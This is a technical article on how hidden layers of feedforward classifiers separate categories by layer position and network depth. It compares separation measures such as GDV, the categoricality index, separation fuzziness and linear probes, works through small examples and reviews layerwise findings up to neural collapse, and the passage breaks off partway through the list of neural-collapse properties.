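# How depth changes category separation in the hidden layers of feedforward classifiers

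## Hidden-layer representations and the two meanings of depth

A feedforward classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of categories. Its layers work in sequence, each turning the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The final list holds one score per category, and the lists in between are the network's internal representations of the input. In trained networks, the representations of items in the same category usually draw closer together from layer to layer, while those of items in different categories move apart. By the early 1990s, cognitive scientists were studying this effect in very small networks as a model of human perception. Machine-learning researchers later studied it to find out what each layer of a deep network contributes.

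### What a multi-layer perceptron computes

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a feedforward network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))), where each function is one layer. The last function is the output layer, and the others are hidden layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, and each number is the activation of one unit. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the simplest feedforward network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

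A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function. A whole layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of biases, and f is the activation function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The older sigmoid function maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Without a nonlinear activation function, several layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a chain of weighted sums amounts to a single weighted sum.

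The standard illustration, which the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* also uses, is the exclusive-or of two bits. Inputs with exactly one 1 form one category, and (0,0) and (1,1) form the other. The four inputs are the corners of a square with the categories on opposite corners, so no straight line separates them. Two ReLU units can make the categories linearly separable. The first applies ReLU to x₁ + x₂ and the second to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Together they map (0,0) to (0,0), both (0,1) and (1,0) to (1,0), and (1,1) to (2,1). The first activation minus twice the second is then 1 for the first category and 0 for the other.

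Those pairs of activations are the hidden layer's representations of the four inputs. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) share a category but started 1.41 apart, farther from each other than from either member of the other category. In the hidden layer they coincide. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1), which also share a category, moved from 1.41 to 2.24 apart. A line can now separate the categories even though one of them has spread out, so being separable by a line is not the same as being tightly clustered.

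A hidden layer of 256 units works the same way, with each input a point in a space of 256 dimensions. The Euclidean distance between two points is the square root of the summed squared differences between their activations. This distance is useful because the rest of the network receives the input only through these activations. If two inputs produce identical activations, no later layer can tell them apart. If their activations h and h′ differ a little, the sums in the next layer differ by W(h − h′), which is small unless the weights are large. Distance is still only a rough guide to what the network can distinguish, since differences in some directions may not affect the next layer's sums. Raw distances also depend on how many units a layer has and how strongly they respond, so comparing layers requires some rescaling.

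### Training and the image sets

A network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them on examples with known categories. The outputs serve as estimated probabilities of the categories. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, write as −Σ t_y ln g_y. Here g_y is the output for category y, and t_y is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest, so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Backpropagation computes how much each weight affected the loss, working backwards from the output layer, and training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

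This formula contains only the outputs. It has no term for the distance between the layer-3 representations of two cat images, so if training shrinks such distances, it does so as a by-product, and the shrinkage needs an explanation.

A network can also fit peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them as test data. Test data matter for studying hidden layers as well as for measuring accuracy. In *How deep is deep enough?*, Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018) scored the layers of MLPs with the generalized discrimination value (GDV), which is 0 when the labels are shuffled at random and falls towards −1 as categories separate. In every layer, the training images scored as better separated than the test images.

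Three sets of small images recur in this research, each with ten categories:

| Data set | Content | Values per image | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, greyscale | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

MNIST is easy, so Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced *Fashion-MNIST*, a harder replacement in the same format made from the retailer Zalando's product photographs. An MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units reached about 87% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 97% on MNIST. CIFAR-10 is harder still for an MLP. Its categories do not overlap (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), but its colour photographs are varied, and an MLP receives each one as a flat list of 3,072 values with no information about which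 pixels are neighbours. Schilling and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 categories were less separated even in the raw pixels, with a GDV of only −0.03, compared with about −0.15 for Fashion-MNIST.

### Layer position and network depth

In this literature, "depth" can mean either layer position (the number of layers an input has passed through at the point of measurement) or network depth (the total number of layers in the network).

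Take one MLP with 5 layers and another with 15, counting the output layer in both. Layer 4 of the 5-layer network is its last hidden layer, and the decision comes one step later. Layer 4 of the 15-layer network has ten more hidden layers between it and the output. The layer position is the same and the network depth is not. (Published counts need some care here. The textbook definition includes the output layer, while the "15 layers" in the networks of Schilling and colleagues are all hidden layers.)

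The claim that deeper layers separate categories better is about one trained network, and can be tested by comparing, say, layer 4 with layer 12 of the 15-layer MLP. The claim that deeper networks separate categories better is about at least two networks, trained separately on the same data. It must also specify which layers to compare. For example, one could compare layer 4 of the short network with layer 4 of the long one, or with layer 14, the long network's own last hidden layer.

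Either claim can hold without the other. If both networks reach the same separation in their last hidden layers, with the short one improving more per layer, then deeper layers separate better within each network, but the extra ten layers do not improve the final separation. If separation instead depends only on layer position, layer 4 separates equally well in both networks, and the longer network ends with better separation only because it has more layers. The CIFAR-10 results of Schilling and colleagues, from MLPs with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers, resemble this second case. The same results also contain an exception to the claim about layers, since the separation score stayed flat or got worse over roughly the first five layers before it improved.

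When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, describe categorical effects growing "as a function of depth", they mean a layer's position in the network. Their experiments include networks with one to more than ten hidden layers, but the larger networks also had harder tasks and often a different architecture, so comparing the networks cannot isolate the effect of adding layers.

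### From speech sounds to hidden units

The interest in distances within and between categories came from research on speech. Liberman and colleagues (1957) tested listeners with synthetic syllables that changed in even steps from one consonant to another, such as from b to d. Listeners were better at telling apart two sounds on opposite sides of the boundary between phonemes than two sounds within one phoneme, though the acoustic differences were similar. This effect became known as categorical perception. According to *Legacy*, Haskins Laboratories' account of its own history, researchers at first believed the effect was peculiar to speech. Others later reported it for colours, musical intervals and faces.

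Researchers now dispute how far the original finding holds for speech. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, argues that it is an artifact of the tasks listeners had to perform, and that listeners encode the auditory signal largely as a continuum. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes a long-standing compromise in which listeners have both a continuous and a categorical mode of hearing. McMurray's objection about task demands does not apply to networks, because experimenters can compute the distance between two representations directly instead of inferring it from listeners' answers. The objection does weaken any argument from networks to human speech perception.

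Direct access also helps identify where the effect comes from. Learning the categories might warp the space, or the inputs might already contain breaks that any representation would inherit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which takes up the question in language models, describes both explanations and notes that they are hard to distinguish in biological systems. In a network, one can measure the distances before and after category learning.

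Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, trained networks with 8 input units and one hidden layer of 2 to 12 units to sort eight "lines" of different lengths into two groups, short and long. They coded the lines in six ways. The simplest code represented line 4 as a single 1 in the fourth place, while the "thermometer" code represented it as four 1s followed by four 0s.

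Each network first learned auto-association, which means reproducing its input as its output. The distances between its hidden-layer representations of every pair of lines served as a baseline. The network then learned to give lines 1 to 4 one name and lines 5 to 8 another while still reproducing the lines. Harnad and colleagues trained 50 auto-association networks for each code and used each network as the starting point for 10 naming networks. Under all six codes, distances shrank within categories and grew between them relative to the baseline.

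They then tested whether the effect came from a narrow hidden layer forcing lines together or from excessive training. It persisted with 12 hidden units, more than the number of inputs, and was already present, in a weaker form, when the networks had only just managed to separate the categories. When they compared independent networks instead of the same network before and after naming, the effect was much weaker and did not appear under every code. Lines left out of the naming phase warped in the expected direction only under codes in which neighbouring lines shared some activity.

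Harnad and colleagues begin their explanation with the sigmoid function, which confines every activation to between 0 and 1. Auto-association spreads the eight lines as far apart as this bounded space and the structure of the inputs allow. Naming then has to pull some of them back together to divide the categories cleanly, and the learning rule pushes hardest on the points nearest the dividing plane.

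*Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) again used a network with one hidden layer, trained first to reconstruct noisy inputs and then on category labels. In the more controlled simulation, each input was a list of N values, each −1 or 1. A randomly chosen k of these values depended on the category, and the rest were noise. For N = 10, 20, 50 and 100, category training separated the categories more and compressed each of them more as k became smaller. When k was large, the categories were already far apart after the reconstruction phase, and labels changed little. The size of the effect thus depends on how much of the category structure the network has learned without labels.

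At the smallest k, compression grew stronger while separation weakened. Thériault and colleagues attribute this to Euclidean distance, because the network suppresses the noise dimensions and all distances shrink in the smaller remaining space, including those between categories. *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), a later study in the same line of research, also found separation and compression in a network trained on images. Both increased sharply as soon as category training began and hardly changed afterwards, though overfitting on a small data set exaggerated the increase.

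Neither Harnad's group nor Thériault's could test the effect of depth, because their networks had a single hidden layer. Thériault's group proposed measuring deeper layers in future work. Three years later, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal stated the claim that is now central to the subject: "the deeper a layer, the stronger the categorical effects".

Researchers study the effect of layer position by scoring how well the categories separate in each layer of a trained network, or by training a linear classifier on one layer's activations to see what it can recover. They also feed in series of images that morph from one category into another and track how far the representation moves at each step. Testing the effect of network depth requires training otherwise similar networks with different numbers of layers, and fewer studies do this. Researchers also use mathematical models to study both effects.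 Some derive the stretching near category boundaries from the training objective, and others calculate how each added layer changes the distances between representations.

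## How category separation is measured

To tell whether layer 8 separates the categories better than layer 3, researchers need a score that turns the labelled points in a layer into one number. Studies of feedforward classifiers mostly use five such scores. The generalized discrimination value (GDV) and the categoricality index compare distances between pairs of items, and separation fuzziness compares variances. Nearest-mean accuracy and linear-probe accuracy measure the fraction of items a simple classifier labels correctly. These scores can rank the same layers differently, and an example small enough to check by hand shows why.

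In the example, categories A and B have two items each, and every layer has a single unit, so each item is a point on a line. In layer 1 the activations are 0 and 2 for A, and 3 and 5 for B. In layer 2 they are 0 and 1 for A, and 4 and 5 for B. In layer 3 they are 0 and 0.1 for A, and 4.9 and 5 for B.

### Distances within and between categories

To compute the GDV, Schilling and colleagues first rescale every unit. They subtract the unit's mean activation over all items, divide by its standard deviation, and halve the result:

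s = ½ · (x − μ) / σ

They then take the Euclidean distances between the rescaled items. For a layer of D units,

GDV = (1/√D) · (mean within-category distance − mean between-category distance).

The within-category mean averages over categories and the between-category mean averages over pairs of categories, so a category with many items counts no more than one with few.

In layer 1 of the example, σ is 1.80 (dividing by the number of items, not one less, to get the variance), so rescaling divides every distance by 3.61. Items of the same category lie 2 apart. Items of different categories lie 3, 5, 1 and 3 apart, an average of 3. The GDV is (2 − 3)/3.61 = −0.28. The same steps give −0.73 in layer 2 and −0.98 in layer 3.

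Rescaling stops a few very active units from dominating the distances. Euclidean distance grows with the number of units, D, so dividing by √D makes wide and narrow layers comparable. The factor ½ makes the score −1 when two equally large categories have each shrunk to a point. Schilling and colleagues tested the score on two artificial round clouds of points centred on (0,0) and (1,1). The clouds scored −0.72 when their standard deviation was 0.2 and −0.14 when it was 1.

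They also present the GDV as comparable between tasks with different numbers of categories, which is only partly true. Rescaling fixes the average squared distance over all pairs of items. If categories are equally large, about half of those pairs join different categories when there are two categories and about nine-tenths do when there are ten, so the same total is spread over more pairs. As a result, ten categories cannot score below about −0.75, even if each has collapsed to a point, while two can reach −1. A GDV of −0.4 is therefore more than halfway to the limit in a ten-category task, but only two-fifths of the way in a two-category task.

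Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use cosine distance instead. If f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the activations that two inputs produce in a layer, their neural distance is

1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Overall strength does not affect the distance, so the activations (1, 2) and (10, 20) are at distance 0. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal chose this distance because it makes layers with different numbers of units easy to compare, and they suggest also trying measures that take amplitude into account. They note that it is not strictly a mathematical distance, because going through an intermediate point can give a smaller total than going directly. For example, a single 90° turn has a distance of 1, but two 45° turns add up to 0.59.

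The categoricality index is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic between two sets of cosine distances, one from 1,000 sampled pairs of test items in the same category and the other from 1,000 sampled pairs in different categories. The statistic is the largest difference, over all distances t, between the share of same-category pairs that lie at most t apart and the share of different-category pairs that do. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

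The example uses absolute distance because the cosine distance between any two positive numbers is zero. In layer 1, both same-category pairs are 2 apart, and the different-category pairs are 1, 3, 3 and 5 apart. At t = 2, 100% of same-category pairs and 25% of different-category pairs are at most t apart, which gives an index of 0.75. In layers 2 and 3, every different-category pair is farther apart than every same-category pair, so the index is 1 in both.

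The clustering index of Mehrer and colleagues (2020) is a simpler alternative. It is the average between-category distance minus the average within-category distance, divided by the sum of the two. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal object that averages hide how much the two sets of distances overlap. If within-category distances are all close to 1 and between-category distances all close to 2, the clustering index is about 0.33 and the categoricality index is 1. If within-category distances are instead spread evenly from 0 to 2, and between-category distances from 1 to 3, the clustering index is still 0.33, but the categoricality index falls to 0.5.

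### Variance within and between categories

He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, define separation fuzziness from two matrices. Let x̄ₖ be the mean of category k, x̄ the mean of all n items, and nₖ the number of items in category k. Then

SS_w = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

SS_b = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ

fuzziness = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺).

SS_w describes how items scatter around their own category mean, and SS_b describes how the category means scatter around the overall mean. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When a layer has one unit, both matrices are single numbers, and fuzziness is the within-category variance divided by the between-category variance. In layer 1 of the example, every item is 1 away from its category mean and both category means are 1.5 away from the overall mean, so fuzziness is 1/2.25 = 0.44. It is 0.25/4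 = 0.063 in layer 2 and 0.0025/6.0025 = 0.0004 in layer 3.

The means of ten categories differ along at most nine directions, so SS_b has no ordinary inverse in a layer with more than nine units. He and Su therefore use the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, written ⁺, which inverts the matrix along the directions in which the means differ and is zero along all others, so scatter within a category raises fuzziness only to the extent that it lies along those directions.

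*Neural Collapse* (2022) reviews research on the state late in training in which the items of each category nearly coincide. It divides the trace that He and Su use by the number of categories, so with ten categories its values are a tenth of theirs.

### Accuracy of a simple classifier

The nearest-mean rule assigns an item to the category whose mean activations are closest to the item's own:

predicted category = the c that minimizes ‖f(x) − μ_c‖.

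*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) computes the means from the training items and reports the rule's error on both training and test items. It uses the training error to find the first layer where the rule is nearly perfect. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the rule's accuracy (agreement with the true labels) from its matching rate (agreement with the network's output). Once a network classifies all its training items correctly, the two are equal on those items. On test items they can differ, and the matching rate may be high only because the rule and the network make the same mistakes.

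In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attach a linear probe to layer k. The probe is a classifier with its own weights that computes softmax(W hₖ + b), where hₖ is the layer's list of activations and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They train W and b on the cross-entropy loss and leave the network unchanged. They prefer linear probes to multi-layer ones mainly because this training problem is convex, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

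Probe accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can predict the category from a layer's activations, not how much information about the category the layer contains. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot contain more of that information than the previous layer did. Alain and Bengio explain that probes still improve from layer to layer because the information in later layers is in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

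The nearest-mean rule is also a linear classifier, because its boundary between two categories is the flat surface halfway between their means. The best linear classifier is therefore at least as accurate on the same items. In the example, the nearest-mean rule uses a threshold of 2.5, which sorts all four items correctly in every layer.

### Where each score stops improving

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
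|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of A | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |
| Activations of B | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 4.9, 5 |
| Best linear accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest-mean accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Categoricality index (absolute distance) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| GDV | −0.28 | −0.73 | −0.98 |
| Separation fuzziness | 0.44 | 0.063 | 0.0004 |

Judged by a linear probe, separation is complete after layer 1. The categoricality index reaches its maximum in layer 2, and the GDV is still improving in layer 3, though by less (0.25) than in layer 2 (0.45). Fuzziness falls about 7-fold from layer 1 to layer 2 and 150-fold from layer 2 to layer 3, so the last layer contributes by far the most on the logarithmic scale that He and Su use. On a linear scale, layer 2 contributes more, because fuzziness drops by 0.38 there and by only 0.06 in layer 3. Two studies that use different measures or scales can therefore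 disagree about where in a network separation happens even if their networks behave identically.

Linear separability reaches its maximum especially early when a layer has many units and the data set is small. In a space of D dimensions, a flat surface can divide D + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one such surface. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could fit its training items perfectly in each of 28 layers on six text data sets, and it could in 152 of the 168 cases. When the fit is this often perfect, training accuracy is a poor measure of a layer, and test accuracy is more useful.

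Studies also differ in whether they measure separation on training or test items. He and Su compute fuzziness on training items, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compute the categoricality index on test items, and Schilling and colleagues mainly use test items for the GDV. Training items tend to look better separated, so overfitting may explain part of any disagreement between these studies.

### What each score leaves out

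Scores also differ in which directions of the space they count. For example, if one unit in a layer of 100 separates two categories perfectly and the other 99 carry random noise, a linear probe with enough training items classifies perfectly. Fuzziness is close to zero because the noise lies outside the direction in which the category means differ. The GDV, however, is about −0.01, close to the score for shuffled labels, because rescaling gives every unit equal weight. When a network learns to suppress noise it could already ignore, the GDV therefore improves greatly while probe accuracy hardly changes.

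Categories that consist of several clusters cause a different problem. In the exclusive-or example, the hidden layer places one category at (0,0) and (2,1) and both items of the other at (1,0). A linear classifier separates the categories perfectly, but the nearest-mean rule misclassifies (0,0), which is closer to the other category's mean. The GDV is only −0.08 and fuzziness is 2. All three scores are poor because (0,0) and (2,1) are far apart, which does not matter for the classification.

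On the four raw inputs of this task, two of the scores wrongly indicate perfect separation. Both category means lie at the centre of the square that the inputs form, so SS_b and its pseudo-inverse are zero, and fuzziness is 0, its best possible score. In real data the means never coincide exactly, and fuzziness would be very large instead. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, computed with Euclidean distances, is 1, also the best possible score. Every same-category pair is farther apart than every different-category pair, but the usual two-sided statistic ignores which distribution is larger. The GDV is correctly positive, at +0.29, because points are farther from their own category than from the other.

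A measure can allow for clusters by looking only at near neighbours. In *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019) join all the items of two categories by the shortest possible network of links (a minimal spanning tree) and count the links S that connect items of different categories. With n and m items in the two categories, their Henze-Penrose statistic is 1 − S(n + m)/(2nm). It is near 0 for thoroughly mixed categories and near 1 for separate ones, and computing it requires no training. Splitting a category into three compact clusters lowers the statistic only slightly, because a few links are enough to connect the clusters. For ten categories, Waagen and colleagues examine the values for all 45 pairs, so they can see when a single pair remains entangled, which an average could hide. The result depends on the choice of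 distance. They note that Euclidean distance may suit unaligned raw images badly, although cosine distance gave them consistent results.

Another approach is to cluster the activations without using the labels. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) groups the activations of two large image networks by density, checks how well the groups match the true categories, and compares this with linear-probe accuracy. The two methods measure different things, since a linear probe can identify a category that clustering would split into several groups.

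The scores also respond differently when something transforms the whole space:

| Score | Stays the same after | Can change after |
|---|---|---|
| GDV | Shifting or rescaling any unit | Rotating the space |
| Categoricality index (cosine distance) | Rotating the space, or rescaling all of one item's activations | Shifting a unit |
| Separation fuzziness | Shifting, rotating, or rescaling all units equally | Rescaling one unit |
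| Nearest-mean accuracy | Shifting, rotating, or rescaling all units equally | Rescaling one unit |
| Best linear accuracy | Shifting, or any invertible linear map | Nonlinear changes |

The weights of the next layer could exactly undo a rotation. Schilling and colleagues measured how much such changes affect the GDV by applying random matrices to 10,000 artificial data sets. The average GDV was −0.115 before the change. The matrices shifted it by up to about 0.1 in either direction and made it slightly worse on average. A small change in the GDV between two layers may therefore reflect only a change of coordinates.

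### Does a probe measure the layer or itself?

Schilling and colleagues prefer the GDV to probes partly because it is "non-invasive". They argue that adding a classifier at a hidden layer and training it distorts the system, so its accuracy no longer describes the original layers. This is true if training the classifier also alters the layers below it. Alain and Bengio avoid the problem by blocking the probe's error signal from reaching the network, so training the probe doesn't change the activations it measures.

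A subtler objection is that a powerful enough probe could learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. As a control, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags were arbitrary, a probe could learn them only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

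A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

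*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, reached 74.5% on random tags. Other tests in the paper, however, indicated that the method learns little. One explanation is that the representation contains enough information about each word's identity to recover the random tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

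For image classifiers, accuracy on test images already guards against pure memorization. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words recur in the training and test sentences. But test images are new, so a probe that had memorized random labels for the training images would score at chance on them.

A probe on an untrained network is a more useful comparison for image classifiers. Alain and Bengio found that a probe's test error on MNIST fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a convolutional network with random weights. Without that baseline, one could mistake the effect of a random nonlinear transformation for the effect of learning.

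Probe scores also depend on how many activations the probe receives. Some layers of Inception v3, a large image network, have hundreds of thousands, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. They acknowledge that this favours a layer with 4,000 activations over one with 426,320, and that they found no simple fair solution.

### Newer measures of linear separability

Probe accuracy depends on an optimizer and doesn't distinguish narrow misses from wide ones. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead propose subtracting every item of category B from every item of category A. The categories are linearly separable exactly when all of these differences lie on one side of some flat surface through the origin. Otherwise, the largest share that can lie on one side of such a surface measures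 how close the categories are to being separable.

This share can exceed the best accuracy of a linear classifier, although Zhang and colleagues state that it never does. If class A has points at 3, 5 and 6 on a line and class B has points at 1, 2 and 4, subtracting each B value from each A value gives nine differences, of which eight are positive (89%). The best threshold classifies five of the six points correctly (83%), so the share is not a lower bound on probe accuracy.

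Finding the best surface exactly is computationally intractable for large data sets, so Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a smooth ratio. For a direction ω and differences m, it is |Σ ω·m| / Σ |ω·m|, maximized over ω. The ratio is 1 for separable categories and near 0 for heavily overlapping ones. They prefer it to Fisher's ratio of between-category to within-category variance, which has no fixed maximum and which they consider sensitive to outliers. In their experiments, which include MLPs trained to tell aeroplanes from cars, they save time by setting ω to the difference between the two category means. The reported score therefore measures separation only along that direction, so a linearly separable layer can score below 1.

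Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, require a boundary that keeps every item of a target category A on one side, and count how many items of the competing category B unavoidably end up on that side too. Their score is

s(A, B) = 1 − (fewest intruders from B) / (number of items in A).

The separation measure s equals 1 when the categories are linearly separable. Otherwise, its value can depend on which category is the target. If A has items at 4 and 5 on a line and B has items at 3 and 6, a boundary that keeps all of A also admits one item of B, so s(A, B) = 0.5. A boundary that keeps all of B admits both items of A, so s(B, A) = 0. An ordinary accuracy figure would not show that B surrounds A.

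Wei and colleagues also prove that the score does not change under a linear map that keeps distinct points distinct. Zhang and colleagues had claimed this for all linear maps, but a matrix of zeros is a counterexample because it sends every item to the same point. Multiplying by a layer's weights can never make categories more linearly separable, because any separating surface after the multiplication corresponds to one before it, so any improvement has to come from the activation function. The multiplication can make categories less separable, for example when an MLP reduces 3,072 pixel values to 256 units.

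Like probe accuracy, the new score can reach its maximum in an early layer. Wei and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image network that includes MLP-like blocks, on 200 categories. They computed a lower bound on the score before and after the activation function in each of 12 blocks. After training, the bound was 1 for 177 categories after the activation function in the first block, and for the same number in every later block. The result for the other 23 is inconclusive, because a lower bound below 1 does not rule out perfect separability.

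## Separation from layer to layer inside one trained network

Researchers who measure category separation in each layer of one trained network nearly always find better separation in later layers. Some find most of the improvement in the first few layers and others in the last two or three, partly because they used different data, types of network, and measures of separation.

### The three phases of the GDV curve

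Schilling and colleagues trained MLPs with 15 hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the GDV of the test images in every layer. One design had 256 units in each layer, and the other narrowed by ten units per layer, from 256 to 116. Both gave almost the same curve, which has up to three phases. The GDV may stay level or get worse at first. It then improves quickly for about five layers, and finally levels off or improves slowly.

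| Data set | Layers before improvement | Layers of rapid improvement | GDV after rapid improvement | Remaining layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 5 | about −0.4 | Level |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 5 | about −0.3 | Level |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | about −0.1 | Slow improvement |

Harder data made the first phase longer and left the categories less separated after the rapid second phase, but the second phase lasted five layers on all three data sets. Even the MNIST networks got only slightly more than halfway to the best possible score for ten categories. In two of the ten MNIST runs, training failed to find a good solution, so the curve describes only networks that have learned their task.

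The CIFAR-10 curve is the least certain of the three. The GDV improved by only about 0.07 from the raw pixels to the end of the rapid phase, and the categories looked hardly better separated in a two-dimensional map of the test images in layer 15 than in a map of the input. Random matrices could shift the GDV of artificial data by more than 0.07, but that data had at most ten dimensions, and chance shifts are probably smaller in a layer of 256 units. Chance is also an unlikely explanation because the curve had the same shape in networks with different numbers of layers.

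Schilling and colleagues suggest that, for complex data, the network must merge and recombine the categories before it can separate them. Results from linear probes support the idea that these early layers do useful work. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP with 12 hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and attached a probe to each layer. The probe on layer 4 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, and the probe on layer 5 reached 98%. The categories therefore became linearly readable in roughly the same layers where the GDV stayed roughly constant. The two groups trained different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but some divergence is expected because the GDV, unlike a probe, gives every unit equal weight.

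Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers after this point the tunnel. These layers added little accuracy but compressed the representations. Their numerical rank, which counts the directions in which the activations vary substantially, fell to about ten, the number of categories. In VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, distances within categories shrank throughout the tunnel while the category means moved apart. Training changed the tunnel's weights much less than those of earlier layers, but resetting them to their starting values still reduced accuracy significantly.

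*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) reports the same difference between early and late layers. Training accuracy rose quickly over the first layers and then nearly stopped, while the rank first grew and then shrank. Linear layers could replace the later MLP layers and still compress each category step by step, because compression only requires shrinking the directions that don't help to tell categories apart. However, a network with no nonlinearity may compress less. In *Flat oceans* (2026), networks with three kinds of nonlinear activation function all developed concentrated categories, to a degree that varied with the function and the layer. A control network whose activation function returned its input unchanged did not show comparable concentration.

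### Networks before and after training

Scores can improve from layer to layer even in an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio found with their probes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore computed the categoricality index both before and after training.

They first trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, from ten random starting points. After training, every layer showed an effect of category learning, and the index was higher in deeper layers. They then measured a convolutional network, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the image and units at different positions share the same weights. Its first layer scored no higher than in an untrained network. The index rose in later layers and was highest in the last hidden layer, which was dense (fully connected, like the layers of an MLP). Even the first layer of the MLP scored higher than the convolutional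 layers.

The third network was VGG16, which has 16 layers and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With random weights, its index was flat across all layers. After training, the first convolutional layers barely differed from this baseline, the middle ones scored somewhat higher, and the last two dense layers scored highest.

The index still rose with layer position in the MLP when Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained the networks without dropout, only slightly less steeply. Dropout, which adds random noise to activations during training, had been a possible explanation for the rise because they had used more of it in later layers, with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Earlier work by Mehrer and colleagues had linked stronger dropout to more categorical representations.

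Even with these controls, the high scores near the output of the convolutional networks may partly reflect layer type rather than position, because the dense layers come last. The MLP avoids this problem because its layers are all the same type, but three layers are too few to reveal a sequence of phases.

Learning can also improve separation without category labels. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network on MNIST. Each layer in this kind of network learns to reproduce the statistics of the layer before it. The GDV of the digits improved over about 30 layers and then slowly worsened. It improved faster for 0, 1 and 6, which look distinct, than for 4, 7 and 9, which resemble one another. Some of the separation in a trained classifier may therefore reflect clusters already in the data, which successive layers can sharpen whether or not the network is trained with labels.

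### Neural collapse

If training continues after a network already classifies every training item correctly, its last hidden layer tends towards a very regular arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this state in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It has four properties:

1. The items of each category nearly coincide with their category mean.
2. The category means lie at equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible.
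3. The output layer's weights for each category point in the same direction as that category's mean.
4. The network's decisions agree with the nearest-mean rule.

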